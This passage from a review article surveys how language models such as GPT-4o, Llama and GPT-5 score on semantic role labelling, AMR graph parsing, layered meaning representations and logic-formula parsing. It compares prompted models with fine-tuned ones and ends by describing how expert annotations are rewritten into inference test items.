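The pipeline lost most of its points before the role-labeling step. GPT-4o marked 14,022 of the 24,167 predicates correctly and chose the right sense for 89% of those. It marked only 11,809 of the 44,609 arguments exactly, and each argument it failed to mark counted as a wrong role. Spaulding and colleagues report 97% accuracy on role labeling alone, but their counts, 10,351 correct roles for 11,809 arguments, give 88%. Both figures are far above the score for the whole pipeline.

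The scoring is strict about phrase boundaries. One sentence begins "To express its determination" and reports that a Chinese regulator "compares this stock reform to a die that has been cast". GPT-4o included the opening words in the phrase for the regulator and left *to* out of the phrase about the die. Only one of its three phrases counted as correct, though a reader would say it had found all three participants. Spaulding and colleagues suspect that examples, or a different way of marking phrases, would have raised the score.

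The 94% figure has its own weaknesses. OntoNotes is an old public collection, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4o saw its annotations in training. The figure is also an average over running text, with no breakdown by construction, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o had overcome GPT-4's difficulty with sentences like "the chair broke".

GPT-4o still seems to mistake some subjects for agents. Spaulding and colleagues ran the same tests on a smaller set of 1,054 pairs, and half of the ARG1s that GPT-4o missed were subjects, the position where an agent normally appears. In a sentence about wineskins containing "They would break", for example, it labelled *they* as the breaker. Such mistakes were much rarer than in the 35-sentence test, since GPT-4o got about 94% of all ARG1s right when it labelled a predicate's arguments together.

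Labelling the arguments together helped most with agents. GPT-4o's accuracy on ARG0 rose from 79% with one argument per prompt to 95% with all of them in the same prompt. This is probably because a model that labels every participant at once is less likely to name two agents for one event, but Spaulding and colleagues did not test this separately.

Smaller models did much worse than GPT-4o, even when the prompt filled in everything but the role. On the 1,054 pairs, with one argument per prompt, GPT-4o scored 87%, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 61%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 51%. Guessing each role in proportion to its frequency would score 37%.

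### Whether the labels fit the model's own judgements

Spaulding and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's role labels were consistent with its judgements of proto-role properties, such as whether a participant in the same event acted deliberately. For each argument in OntoNotes, they had the model judge several properties and assign a role in a single reply.

GPT-4o's labels fit its own judgments about the arguments well. Of the arguments it judged to have chosen to take part in the event, it labelled 78% ARG0 and 15% ARG1. Of those it judged not to have chosen, it labelled 11% ARG0 and 66% ARG1. The 78% figure shows a strong association, since ARG0 makes up 31% of the set. Change of state, which is typical of patients, had a weaker association with ARG1. GPT-4o labelled 71% of the arguments it judged to have changed as ARG1, against 44% of those it judged unchanged.

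The exception is movement, which Dowty's theory lists as a property of agents. When GPT-4o judged that an argument had moved, it labeled that argument ARG1 more often than ARG0. Earlier researchers had found that movement is not associated with ARG0 in human annotations either.

This is evidence that GPT-4o treats ARG0 and ARG1 as more than arbitrary codes. It is weaker evidence that the model had a stable view of the event before answering, because the reply format put the property judgements ahead of the role, so GPT-4o could have worked out the label from the answers it had just written. Consistent answers can also be wrong.

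Prompting for proto-role properties did not make the labels more accurate overall. The two questions about volition and change of state lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on OntoNotes from 93.6% to 89.0%. Prompting for the properties did help with some sentences. For example, GPT-4o labelled the wineskins correctly only when the prompt also asked about these properties.

### Training a model on the scheme

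The models discussed so far were only prompted. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on thousands of annotated sentences, so it can learn conventions that are hard to convey in a prompt. In *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the same small models before and after fine-tuning, using Llama 3 8B for English and Qwen2.5 7B for Chinese.

Their system first looks up every word that could be a predicate and adds the dictionary's explanations to the prompt. The model then rewrites the sentence with special symbols around the predicates. For each predicate, the system retrieves the descriptions of its numbered roles, and the model rewrites the sentence again with tags around the arguments. After both steps, the model checks its output and may correct it.

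The tests come from two public contests, CoNLL-2009 and CoNLL-2012. CoNLL-2012 draws on OntoNotes and requires models to identify the whole phrase for each argument, while CoNLL-2009 requires only its main word. An answer counts when the predicate, the argument and the role are all correct. Scores are F1 values from 0 to 100.

| English test set | Llama 3 before fine-tuning | Llama 3 after fine-tuning | Best earlier system |
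|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2009, *Wall Street Journal* | 2.17 | 89.07 | 88.70 |
| CoNLL-2009, Brown corpus | 3.01 | 81.14 | 80.40 |
| CoNLL-2012 | 6.88 | 85.61 | 85.45 |

Across all their tests, including Chinese ones and versions with the predicates already marked, the unadapted models scored between 2 and 25. They had the same retrieved role descriptions as the fine-tuned models, so access to the dictionary was not enough for good scores. These low scores understate what the models could tell about the sentences. Llama 3.1, a closely related model, chose the right role for about half of the arguments that Spaulding and colleagues had marked for it. In the tagging system, an unadapted model also has to reproduce the sentence word for word with the right symbols in the right places, and a mistake there makes its answer count as wrong.

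After fine-tuning, the models scored only 0.16 to 0.74 points higher in English than earlier systems, which used BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018. When the test marked the predicates in advance, an older system that also uses grammatical analysis still scored higher, with 88.59 against 88.12 on CoNLL-2012.

The retrieved role descriptions still helped after the model was trained. On a Chinese PropBank test, the full system scored 88.3, compared with 86.4 without the descriptions and 80.4 without the descriptions, predicate look-up or self-correction.

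A fine-tuned model's score shows that the model can learn PropBank's conventions from tens of thousands of sentences. Unlike a prompted score, it reveals little about what the model could do with semantic roles before it was trained on the labels.

Good examples in a prompt can close much of the gap with models trained for the task. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Sun and colleagues in which ChatGPT scored 82.8 on CoNLL-2012. The prompt marked the predicate and included annotated sentences similar to the one ChatGPT had to label. Similarly, in the follow-up by Bonn and colleagues, examples with the same verb and construction helped most.

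### Roles with English names

PropBank numbers its roles verb by verb, which might be enough to explain why prompted models do badly. Testing models on FrameNet can partly check this explanation, because FrameNet's roles have descriptive names. For example, in "Your contribution to Goodwill", *your* is the Donor and *to Goodwill* is the Recipient.

In *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?*, Devasier, Mediratta and Li (2025) marked the word that evokes the frame, named the frame, and asked the model to find the phrases that fill the frame's roles. The prompt included about five annotated examples per frame. The table gives F1 on FrameNet's test set for a selection of models from 2024.

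| Model | Prompted with examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 24.9 | 72.4 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 45.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 49.8 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.8 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | not tested |

Fine-tuned models again scored higher than the best earlier system trained on the same sentences, which scored 75.5. Another earlier system, which also learned from FrameNet's illustrative example sentences, scored higher than all of them, at 81.3.

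The prompted models still did poorly with descriptive names. GPT-4o scored 59.2, well below the fine-tuned models, even though it did not have to find the predicate or choose the frame. It still had to mark each phrase exactly, the step at which it had failed most often in the PropBank pipeline.

The answer format also affects scores. GPT-4o mini scored 47.1 when it listed each role with its phrase in JSON, but 34.2 when it had to insert tags into the sentence. The two Qwen models in this comparison also scored higher with the list. Spaulding and colleagues had used inserted tags in their pipeline and suspected that the tags confused GPT-4o.

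Models learn the scheme from relatively little training data. Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 45.1 to 61.9 after fine-tuning on 5% of the training data, which put it above GPT-4o prompted with examples. With 25% of the data it scored 74.6, close to its final 78.5. It also did fairly well on frames missing from the training data, scoring 70.8, but dropped to 51.5 on unseen roles. Devasier and colleagues attribute the difference to role names such as Agent and Time, which recur across many frames, whereas the unseen roles tend to be specialised.

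The models did worse on informal, user-written text from outside FrameNet, where GPT-4o scored 38.7 and the fine-tuned Phi-4 53.3, while a parser from 2014 scored 57.0. Problems with the answer key may explain part of the drop. It contains roles that FrameNet does not define, and when Devasier and colleagues looked at Phi-4's errors, they often preferred its answer to the annotation.

### Where the published scores stop

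All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Devasier and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length before answering and expected such models to do significantly better.

The most recent PropBank score for a prompted model appears to come from *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, May 2026). The paper reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 42.2 on CoNLL-2012 when given definitions of the roles but no worked examples. A labelling program built on DeBERTa, a successor of BERT, scored 87.5.

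gpt-oss-120b's score rose to 44.3 when the prompt also included a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The precision and recall that Youm and colleagues report for the first run give a score of 40.3, so the gain may have been closer to four points than two. It came from better phrase boundaries, and the choice of roles did not improve. In a sentence about which fruit "fetches the best price", the model first marked only the word *Fruit* as ARG0. With the grammatical analysis, it marked the whole phrase, including the long description of the fruit's colour. Only the second answer counts as correct, although both identify the same participant.

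No PropBank role-labelling scores seem to have appeared for the strongest models of 2026. *The Multilingual FrameNet Corpus* (Fiumanò, Lazzari and colleagues, August 2026) still described language models as weaker than specialised parsers unless fine-tuned, but it was summarising earlier studies and ran no prompted models of its own. *FrameBench* (September 2026) tests whether models distinguish the situations that one verb can evoke, and deliberately avoids asking for frame or role labels.

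Newer models do well on some other kinds of linguistic annotation. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) ran 48 models on nine tasks in English, such as sorting the conversational uses of *like*, and found high agreement with human labels on several. Their software gives the model the exact word or phrase to classify. A high score is more comparable to GPT-4o's 94% than to its 23%, because the model doesn't have to find the phrase itself.

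## Asking models to write whole meaning graphs

Role labelling deals with one predicate at a time, and a researcher can make it easier by supplying the roleset or marking the phrases. A model that writes an AMR graph has to choose every sense and fill every role itself, and also pick the top node, mark negation, link each participant to all of its roles and follow conventions that PropBank does not have. Prompted models of 2023 and 2024 did this badly. Their scores alone do not show whether they misread the sentences or did not know the scheme, but several later experiments help to distinguish the two.

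### Thirty sentences judged by hand

In *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to write AMR graphs for 30 sentences, ten each from AMR 3.0, *The Little Prince* and websites published in 2023. One prompt asked only for an AMR parse of the sentence. Another also showed five sentences with their graphs, chosen for their similarity to the test sentence.

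The team scored the outputs by hand at two levels. Level 1 covers the form of the graph, its top node, its main event and whether the whole graph is acceptable. Level 2 covers whether the main events that the model identified correctly have all their arguments and modifiers, each in the right place.

The scoring was lenient. For events and arguments, the team ignored PropBank sense numbers, accepted synonyms and gave credit for ARG0 where the gold graph had ARG1. An AMR expert judged a graph acceptable if it was a valid analysis of the sentence under the guidelines, even if it differed from the gold graph, and forgave small formatting errors.

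| Level 1 criterion | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-3, five examples | ChatGPT, five examples | GPT-4, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an AMR graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right main event | 40% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Right top node | 40% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Acceptable as a whole | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Given five examples, all three models produced the right format and usually found the main event, but almost none of their graphs were acceptable. For GPT-4, about three sentences, or 10%, had acceptable graphs. The models did best on verbs with a simple subject and object. For example, in a sentence about the K-pop industry constantly churning out new songs, GPT-4 found the verb, both arguments and most of the modifiers.

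Bracketed graphs are an unusual request for a chatbot, so Ettinger and colleagues also asked for the same analysis in plain English. They had the model name the sentence's main event, the event's arguments, and the modifiers of each. The table compares GPT-4's Level 2 results in the two formats.

| Level 2 criterion | Graph, five examples | Plain English, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| All arguments of the event present | 50% | 60% |
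| All modifiers of the event present | 50% | 40% |
| All modifiers of the arguments present | 40% | 40% |
| Something added that does not belong | 40% | 30% |

With 30 sentences, differences of this size mean little. GPT-4 also tended to make similar mistakes in its graphs and its English answers. In "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows", the only event is the waking, and the house and the darkness together are what he woke to. GPT-4 found two events in both formats, and the arguments and modifiers it then assigned made no sense. In a sentence that begins "There was no issue as we boarded the train", it chose the boarding as the main event in both formats, although the main clause is about the absence of a problem.

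Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the errors probably reflect real limits in how the models analyse meaning, because the errors persist without the graph format. The angry house example supports this, since treating one event as two is a misreading under any scheme. The train sentence is weaker evidence. A reader who understood it perfectly might still name the boarding when asked for the "primary event". The English prompt removed the brackets but still asked for a linguist's breakdown into arguments and modifiers.

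The acceptability figures also lack a baseline, because the expert did not rate graphs produced by a specialised parser or a second person. In the study by Opitz and Frank, an annotator accepted about 60% of parsers' graphs for difficult sentences. The judges and sentences were different, but the gap between 60% and 10% is large.

### A check on sentences from 2023

Ettinger and colleagues used the ten newer sentences to test whether the models had seen AMR 3.0 or the *Little Prince* annotations during training. They took the sentences from news sites and blogs, all dated January 2023 or later. One of the researchers made the gold annotation by correcting graphs from a parser called SPRING.

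Without examples, GPT-4 found the main event in three of the ten new sentences, three of the ten from *The Little Prince* and six of the ten from AMR 3.0. None of its graphs was acceptable. With five examples, and after the team repaired its formatting by hand, GPT-4 had a Smatch score of 0.47 on the new sentences and 0.51 on each of the older sets. AMRBart scored 0.79 on the new sentences and 0.75 to 0.78 on the older ones.

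GPT-4 therefore did slightly worse on new text, but there is no sign that it was reproducing memorized graphs, and its scores were low everywhere. With ten sentences per group, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. AMRBart's score on the new sentences may be slightly too high, since SPRING is also built on BART and the two parsers may share tendencies that remained after the correction.

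### GPT-4o on the full test set

Two years later, Li and Fowlie (2025) ran a much larger test in *GPT makes a poor AMR parser*. They tested several GPT-3.5 models on the test set of AMR 2.0, an earlier release, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on the whole test set of AMR 3.0. Many outputs were not valid graphs, so a script corrected mismatched brackets and similar faults before scoring. The table gives Smatch scores for the corrected outputs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

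| Model and prompt | Valid graphs as written | Valid after correction | Smatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 15% | 33% | 14 |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 72% | 99% | 41 |
| GPT-3.5, one example with reasoning | 69% | 97% | 36 |
| GPT-3.5, five similar examples | 82% | 99% | 50 |
| GPT-4o, one example with reasoning | 73% | 95% | 55 |
| GPT-4o, five similar examples | 86% | 98% | 60 |

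LeakDistill, a specialised parser from 2023, scores 84.6 on the same AMR 3.0 test set. GPT-4o's best result is closer to that of JAMR, one of the first AMR parsers, which scored 58 in 2014 on a different, older set of sentences.

Chain-of-thought prompts, in which the example includes the intermediate steps as well as the finished graph, lowered GPT-3.5's score from 41 to 36. To find out why, Li and Fowlie read the outputs for six sentences under two versions of the prompt. They counted 96 mistakes, with at least one in every output.

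One of the sentences, a question about getting change from a bank, begins "Do they not realise that you don't get". The gold graph has a minus sign on *realise* and another on *get*. GPT-3.5 put a minus sign on *realise* because of the word *not*. Its reasoning for the second negation was that the polarity should now change, so it replaced the minus with a plus. Its final graph has no negation. The steps look sensible on their own, but AMR does not let one negation cancel another in a different clause, and nothing in the worked example suggested that it did.

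Li and Fowlie also broke down GPT-4o's score of 60 by type of information. Ignoring the labels on the edges raised the score to 67, and ignoring PropBank's sense numbers raised it to 61. Both are still far below the specialised parser's 84.6, so wrong labels on otherwise correct graphs explain only part of the gap. GPT-4o scored 67 for finding the right concepts, 56 for numbered arguments, 41 for reentrancy and 32 for negation.

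### What GrAPES showed about GPT-4o

GrAPES is more informative because it scores each phenomenon separately. Li and Fowlie used its categories from the AMR 3.0 test set. The table gives a selection of the results, with AMRBart for comparison.

| Category | GPT-4o, five examples | AMRBart | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words rare in AMR's training data | 61 | 69 | 676 |
| Words absent from AMR's training data | 61 | 45 | 117 |
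| Wikipedia links that are hard to guess | 33 | 9 | 277 |
| Frequent predicate senses | 46 | 86 | 1,654 |
| Passives | 47 | 76 | 83 |
| Subjects that undergo the event ("I fell") | 21 | 71 | 48 |
| Words that need several nodes | 14 | 84 | 50 |
| Ellipsis (words left out) | 12 | 55 | 33 |
| Commands | 4 | 66 | 76 |

GPT-4o scored the same on rare words as on words that never occur in AMR's training data, while AMRBart's score fell from 69 on the rare words to 45 on the unseen ones. This makes sense, because AMRBart learned from all of that data and GPT-4o saw only five sentences of it per prompt. Across all paired categories of seen and unseen items, including names and dates, GPT-4o averaged 71 on seen items and 57 on unseen ones. Li and Fowlie report this as a drop of 10%, but their averages imply 20%. AMRBart's average fell by 38%, from 93 to 58.

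GPT-4o's general knowledge also helped it with Wikipedia links. AMR labels a named entity with the title of its Wikipedia page, which can't always be worked out from the sentence alone. In one sentence from the training data, "the Church" is linked to "Catholic_Church". GPT-4o found 33% of such titles, and AMRBart found 9%.

The worst scores came on conventions that a reader could not work out from the sentence. AMR represents *teacher* as a person who teaches, using two nodes joined by an edge. A model that writes a single *teacher* node fails the item even though it has the meaning right. AMR also marks commands with a special relation, which GPT-4o almost never included. Li and Fowlie classify these categories as specific to AMR, along with PropBank senses and roles, ellipsis, and special entities such as dates. GPT-4o averaged 25 on this group and 48 over all categories, while AMRBart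 averaged 69 and 72.

They suggest that the models had seen too little AMR. Even if GPT-4o's training data included all of AMR 3.0, that is a tiny amount compared with the Python code online, and models write Python well.

Unfamiliar conventions do not so easily explain why GPT-4o did better on passives than on sentences like "I fell". In both, the subject undergoes the event. GPT-4o had the necessary nodes for 57% of the passive items and drew the right edge in 47%, so it succeeded about four times in five when the nodes were there. For sentences like "I fell", it had the nodes in 52% of items and the right edge in 21%, or about two times in five. This last figure is based on only around 25 items, but GPT-4 also mislabelled most subjects of verbs without objects in the role-labelling test by Bonn and colleagues. A passive verb form signals that its subject is not the agent, and "I fell"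 contains no such signal.

### Separating the layers of meaning

AMR mixes different kinds of information in one graph and leaves some out, including tense and the scope of words like *every*. "Every cow ate an apple" can mean that each cow had its own apple or that they all shared one, and AMR does not distinguish the two readings. *YARN is All You Knit* (Pavlova, Amblard and Guillaume, 2024) introduces YARN, a scheme that keeps an AMR-like graph of predicates and arguments at the centre and adds other kinds of meaning as layers that a researcher can switch on or off.

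In "I couldn't find the newspaper", the central graph contains only the finding, the person who would do it and the thing to be found. It is the same graph as for "I found a newspaper". The other layers attach to it or to each other:

| Layer | What it attaches to | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | the finding | the event is a possibility |
| Negation | the possibility | the possibility did not exist |
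| Time | the possibility | this was in the past |

Negation attaches to the possibility because the sentence denies that the speaker was able to find the newspaper. In the sentence about the cows, YARN links one quantifier to the other, and the order of the link shows whether the reading involves one apple or many.

The matching score, SmatchY, comes from de Vergnette, Amblard and Guillaume (2025), *Evaluation Framework for Layered Meaning Representation*. It works like Smatch but pairs the nodes with an exact method. It then discards statements from layers that are not being examined, along with anything that depended on those statements, and computes F1 on the rest.

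Their example, "I also struggle with passwords", breaks into 16 statements. A researcher interested only in time and quantification drops the layer containing *also*, then the statements that only declare that a layer exists, which leaves seven. Five of these describe the struggling, its two participants and their roles. Another places the event in the present, and the last states that the passwords exist.

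The last of these deletions matters because almost every sentence has a time layer, so a parser could earn points for including one regardless of its content. Across 100 annotated sentences, the structures of two sentences chosen at random scored 0.45 on average when compared with each other. After de Vergnette and colleagues removed these easy matches, the average fell to 0.20.

In *Semantic Parsing for Evaluating Large Language Models* (May 2026), De Vergnette and Amblard tested several language models by having them write YARN structures, either as JSON or in a notation modelled on logic. Some prompts already contained part of the analysis, which improved some models' results and worsened others'. The results depended heavily on both the output format and the prompt, and no single set-up was best across the models.

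The models captured time and negation more reliably than quantification. De Vergnette and Amblard regard time and negation as closer to the surface, which fits English. Tense usually shows in the verb and negation in a word such as *not*, but no word in "Every cow ate an apple" shows how many apples there were. Overall, De Vergnette and Amblard still found the models' ability to write fully formal representations limited. On AMR, however, negation was the weakest of GPT-4o's sub-scores.

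### Checking the answer with a theorem prover

All of the scores above count matching pieces, so they share Smatch's weakness of giving a good score to a graph with the wrong meaning. Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, avoided it by having models write formulas in first-order logic, which has exact rules of inference. In their notation, "There is no biker jumping" becomes:

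```
-exists e1 x2.(biker(x2) & jump(e1) & (subj(e1) = x2))
```

The hyphen means *not*. The formula is true if there is no event e1 and individual x2 such that x2 is a biker, e1 is a jump and x2 is the subject of e1.

A program called a theorem prover can compare a model's formula with the gold formula by trying to derive each from the other. If it succeeds in both directions, the formulas are logically equivalent, even if their parts are ordered differently or their variables have different names. Funakura and colleagues use two invented errors to show how this differs from counting matches. In one, the gold formula describes a jump and the prediction describes a high jump. In the other, the gold formula makes someone the subject of eating and the prediction makes them the object. Both predictions score 0.5 for overlap, but the prover can derive the jump from the high jump, while it can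 derive neither eating formula from the other.

The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with five randomly chosen examples in the prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned T5-Base, a small model from 2020, on 2,392 sentences paired with their formulas. The test set had 2,580 sentences.

| Model | Identical to the gold formula | Logically equivalent | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, fine-tuned | 67.4% | 68.9% | 88.0 |
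| GPT-5 | 31.8% | 51.4% | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 49.3% | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.8% | 47.4% | 73.3 |

GPT-4o had an overlap score of 81.6, but fewer than half of its formulas meant the same as the gold formula. Checking equivalence with a prover was also fairer to the prompted models than requiring an exact match, since about a fifth of GPT-5's formulas were written differently from the gold version but equivalent to it. T5-Base gained only 1.5 points when equivalent formulas were counted, because it had learned in training to write formulas almost exactly as the gold ones are written.

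Only about 1% of the formulas from GPT-4o and GPT-5 broke the rules of the notation, whereas GPT-4o had produced invalid AMR graphs 14% of the time when given five examples. The difference may come from the notation or from the sentences, which in this test were short descriptions of everyday scenes.

An equivalence test is only as reliable as its reference formulas, which in this case came from a rule-based program. Funakura and colleagues filtered the program's output using pairs of sentences that people had judged to imply or contradict each other, keeping a pair only if the prover's result from the formulas matched the human judgment. This removes many bad formulas but leaves some odd ones.

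For "Three boys are jumping in the leaves", the gold formula has a single individual who is a boy and is "three". For a man and a woman sitting "on the bench", the gold formula has two bench variables, one for each sitter, and does not require them to be the same bench. A model that put both people on one bench would have the better reading, but the prover would mark it wrong, because the model's formula would imply the gold formula but not the reverse. T5-Base could learn these conventions from the training set, while GPT-5 had to guess them from five examples. Sentences with *and* were a major source of failure for both.

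The team ran GPT-5 with reasoning effort set to minimal, so it did little of the step-by-step work that distinguishes it from older models. Its score of 51.4%, from October 2025, is therefore a lower bound on what it could do.

### Why older parsers score higher

GPT-4o is far more capable than BART or T5, yet it scores lower than AMR parsers built on them, which Yuen and colleagues call a paradox. General models may be unable to do the analysis of meaning that AMR requires, or they may be able to do much of it but not know AMR's conventions. If the conventions are the obstacle, even a small general model should improve sharply after training on AMR.

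In *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing* (August 2025), Ho fine-tuned four compact models on the AMR 3.0 training set, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights and runs on a home graphics card. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored highest at 80.4. Yuen and colleagues cite a score of 80 for a 2025 parser by Barta and colleagues, who trained a Llama model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs.

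The table puts these results in order of date. All scores are Smatch on the AMR 3.0 test set.

| System | Date | How it learned AMR | Smatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRBart | 2022 | fine-tuning | 84.2 |
| Flan-T5 parser | 2023 | fine-tuning | 83 |
| LeakDistill | 2023 | fine-tuning | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 2025 | five examples in the prompt | 60 |
| Llama with reinforcement learning | 2025 | training with rewards | 80 |
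| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | August 2025 | fine-tuning | 80.4 |
| AMRBart with GPT-4o repairs | November 2026 | fine-tuning, then a repair prompt | 84.5 |

Llama 3.2 at this size is much weaker than GPT-4o at almost everything else, yet after fine-tuning it scored 20 points higher. The systems in the table that trained on AMR all scored higher than GPT-4o, the only one that did not. Training on AMR therefore explains most of the paradox, and age and general ability matter less. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to analyse sentences better, so this does not prove that GPT-4o could already analyse the sentences fully and lacked only the notation.

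The newer fine-tuned models still trail AMRBart by about four points, possibly because AMRBart was also trained on 200,000 news sentences that another parser had annotated automatically, while Ho's models were trained with only the computing power of a home computer. Scores on this test may also be near a ceiling. They are already about as high as human annotators' scores, so a parser that understood sentences better than AMRBart might not score higher.

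### GPT-4o as a repairer

In November 2026, Yuen and colleagues described a system in which AMRBart writes the graph and GPT-4o looks for mistakes in meaning and corrects them. GPT-4o therefore never has to build a graph from scratch.

The process has four steps:

1. AMRBart turns the sentence into a graph, and a companion model turns the graph back into an English sentence.
2. GPT-4o breaks the original sentence down using a checklist that covers events, roles, negation, quantities, attachment and similar matters.
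3. It compares this breakdown with the reconstructed sentence. Where they differ, it decides whether the graph is to blame or the companion model merely worded the sentence badly.
4. It makes at most two corrections, and only when its stated confidence is at least 0.70. A program then checks that the result is a valid graph.

The instructions tell GPT-4o that the graph is probably right and that it should change nothing by default. In one version of the system, the prompt also includes automatic analyses of the sentence, such as its grammatical tree and role labels from another program.

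AMRBart's graph for "The teacher asked the student to leave" made the teacher the one who would leave. GPT-4o repaired it by moving a single edge from the teacher to the student. AMRBart had also swapped the two roles of *concern* in a sentence about China being concerned about Iraq, and GPT-4o swapped them back.

| Test set and measure | AMRBart alone | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o and automatic analyses |
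|---|---|---|---|
| GrAPES, SemBLEU | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.706 |
| GrAPES, Smatch | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.822 |
| AMR 3.0, SemBLEU | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.728 |
| AMR 3.0, Smatch | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.845 |

The GrAPES figures cover 1,471 sentences, mostly from the parts of the suite built or collected to be difficult. GPT-4o changed 31% of those graphs and 6% of the graphs for AMR 3.0. Wrong numbered arguments were the most common fault on GrAPES, at 23% of repairs. A manual check of one run found 91% accuracy. GPT-4o achieved about two thirds of the SemBLEU gain on GrAPES without the automatic analyses.

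These gains are evidence that GPT-4o can recognise who did what to whom in sentences where AMRBart gets it wrong, although GPT-4o alone produces much worse graphs. Comparing two English sentences is a more familiar task for it than writing AMR, and the parser has already handled AMR's conventions. The evidence is limited because the checklist specified which aspects of meaning to check. A simpler prompt that only asked GPT-4o to repair the graph gave unstable results, with missed errors and unjustified changes. On ordinary AMR 3.0 sentences, the Smatch gain was only 0.003.

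Yuen and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-4o with other models. GPT-4o mini missed necessary repairs, while GPT-5.2 and o3, which reason before they answer, tended to make unnecessary ones. Google's Gemma 4, a 2026 model with 31 billion parameters, brought no significant improvement, and the prompt transferred poorly to Claude, Gemini and Grok models. These results are not a reliable ranking of the models, because the team had developed the prompt for GPT-4o. A model that changes more than the instructions allow may understand the sentence but follow the instructions badly. A newer model may also lose points for a defensible analysis that differs from the gold graph.

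The study does not give a score for any of these newer models writing AMR graphs from scratch. The only general model in the table of Smatch scores that works from a prompt alone is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

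## Turning annotations into tests that need no knowledge of the scheme

Researchers can keep a model's unfamiliarity with AMR or PropBank from affecting its score by showing the model only ordinary sentences and using the experts' annotations to write the questions or determine the answers. For example, PropBank labels the child ARG1 in "The dog bit the child", so a researcher can ask "Who was bitten?" and take the answer from that label.

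### From role judgements to inference questions

One early format for such tests was textual entailment, also called natural language inference. A system reads a text and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether a person who read the text would conclude that the hypothesis is probably true. The best-known collection in 2017, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, had about 569,000 pairs based on photo captions, and researchers competed for the highest overall score on it. FraCaS, an older set that experts wrote by hand, sorted its items by phenomenon but had too few to train a neural network.

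White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017), in *Inference is Everything*, proposed getting both size and sorting by rewriting existing annotations as inference pairs. One of their sources was a set of proto-role judgements about the participants marked in PropBank. An item takes four steps to make:

1. The text is "The antibody killed the virus", in which the antibody is a marked participant of *killed*.
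2. An annotator has rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it is that the antibody caused the killing. The rating here was 5, "very likely".
3. A template turns the annotator's question into a statement: "The antibody caused the killing to happen."
4. A rating of 4 or 5 makes the pair "entailed", and a rating of 1 to 3 makes it "not entailed".

The system receives only the two sentences. Each hypothesis comes from one known property, such as causing the event or changing location, so researchers can sort the system's errors by property.

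White and colleagues rewrote two other resources in the same way and checked 100 random pairs from each.

| Source of the annotation | Example of a text and hypothesis | Pairs | Correct labels | Grammatical hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-role judgements | "Later, he marketed glue." / "He changes location during the marketing." (not entailed) | 154,607 | 94% | 92% |
| Ratings of paraphrases for FrameNet sentences | "So our work must continue." / "So our labor must continue." (entailed) | 154,605 | 85% | 77% |
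| Pronoun annotations | "The bird ate the pie and it died." / the same sentence with *the bird* in place of *it* (entailed) | 3,661 | 98% | 96% |

The Stanford corpus scored 91% for labels and 96% for grammar on the same check. Except for the paraphrases, then, the labels from automatic rewriting were not noticeably worse than those from crowd workers.

White and colleagues then trained a neural network on the rewritten pairs. It did best on paraphrases, worse on proto-roles and worst on pronouns. This ranking may partly reflect the amount of training data, since the pronoun set is about 40 times smaller than the other two. About 65% of the proto-role pairs are labelled "not entailed", so a system that always gave that answer would score about 65%.

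*Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to 13 existing datasets covering seven phenomena, producing more than half a million pairs. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reviews inference datasets of this kind, which target specific phenomena and so give a more detailed evaluation than one general score.

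### Editing a sentence through its graph

Rewriting annotations works only for sentences that people have already annotated. An AMR parser can produce a graph for almost any English sentence, and a program can then change one thing in the graph and turn the result back into English. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. A parser based on BART turns the sentence into an AMR graph.
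2. A rule edits the graph.
3. A second BART model writes an English sentence from the edited graph. This sentence is the foil.
4. A filter, itself a model trained on inference, compares the foil with the original and discards it if the meaning has not changed in the required way.

The system has five kinds of edit. The table applies them to "The big dog bit the child".

| Edit | Change in the graph | Foil |
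|---|---|---|
| Negation | a minus sign on the biting | The big dog did not bite the child. |
| Role swap | the dog and the child change places | The child bit the big dog. |
| Removal | an outer node disappears | The big dog bit. |
| Antonym | *big* becomes *small* | The small dog bit the child. |
| Broader term | *dog* becomes *animal* | The big animal bit the child. |

The last two rely on WordNet, a database of English words that lists opposites and more general terms.

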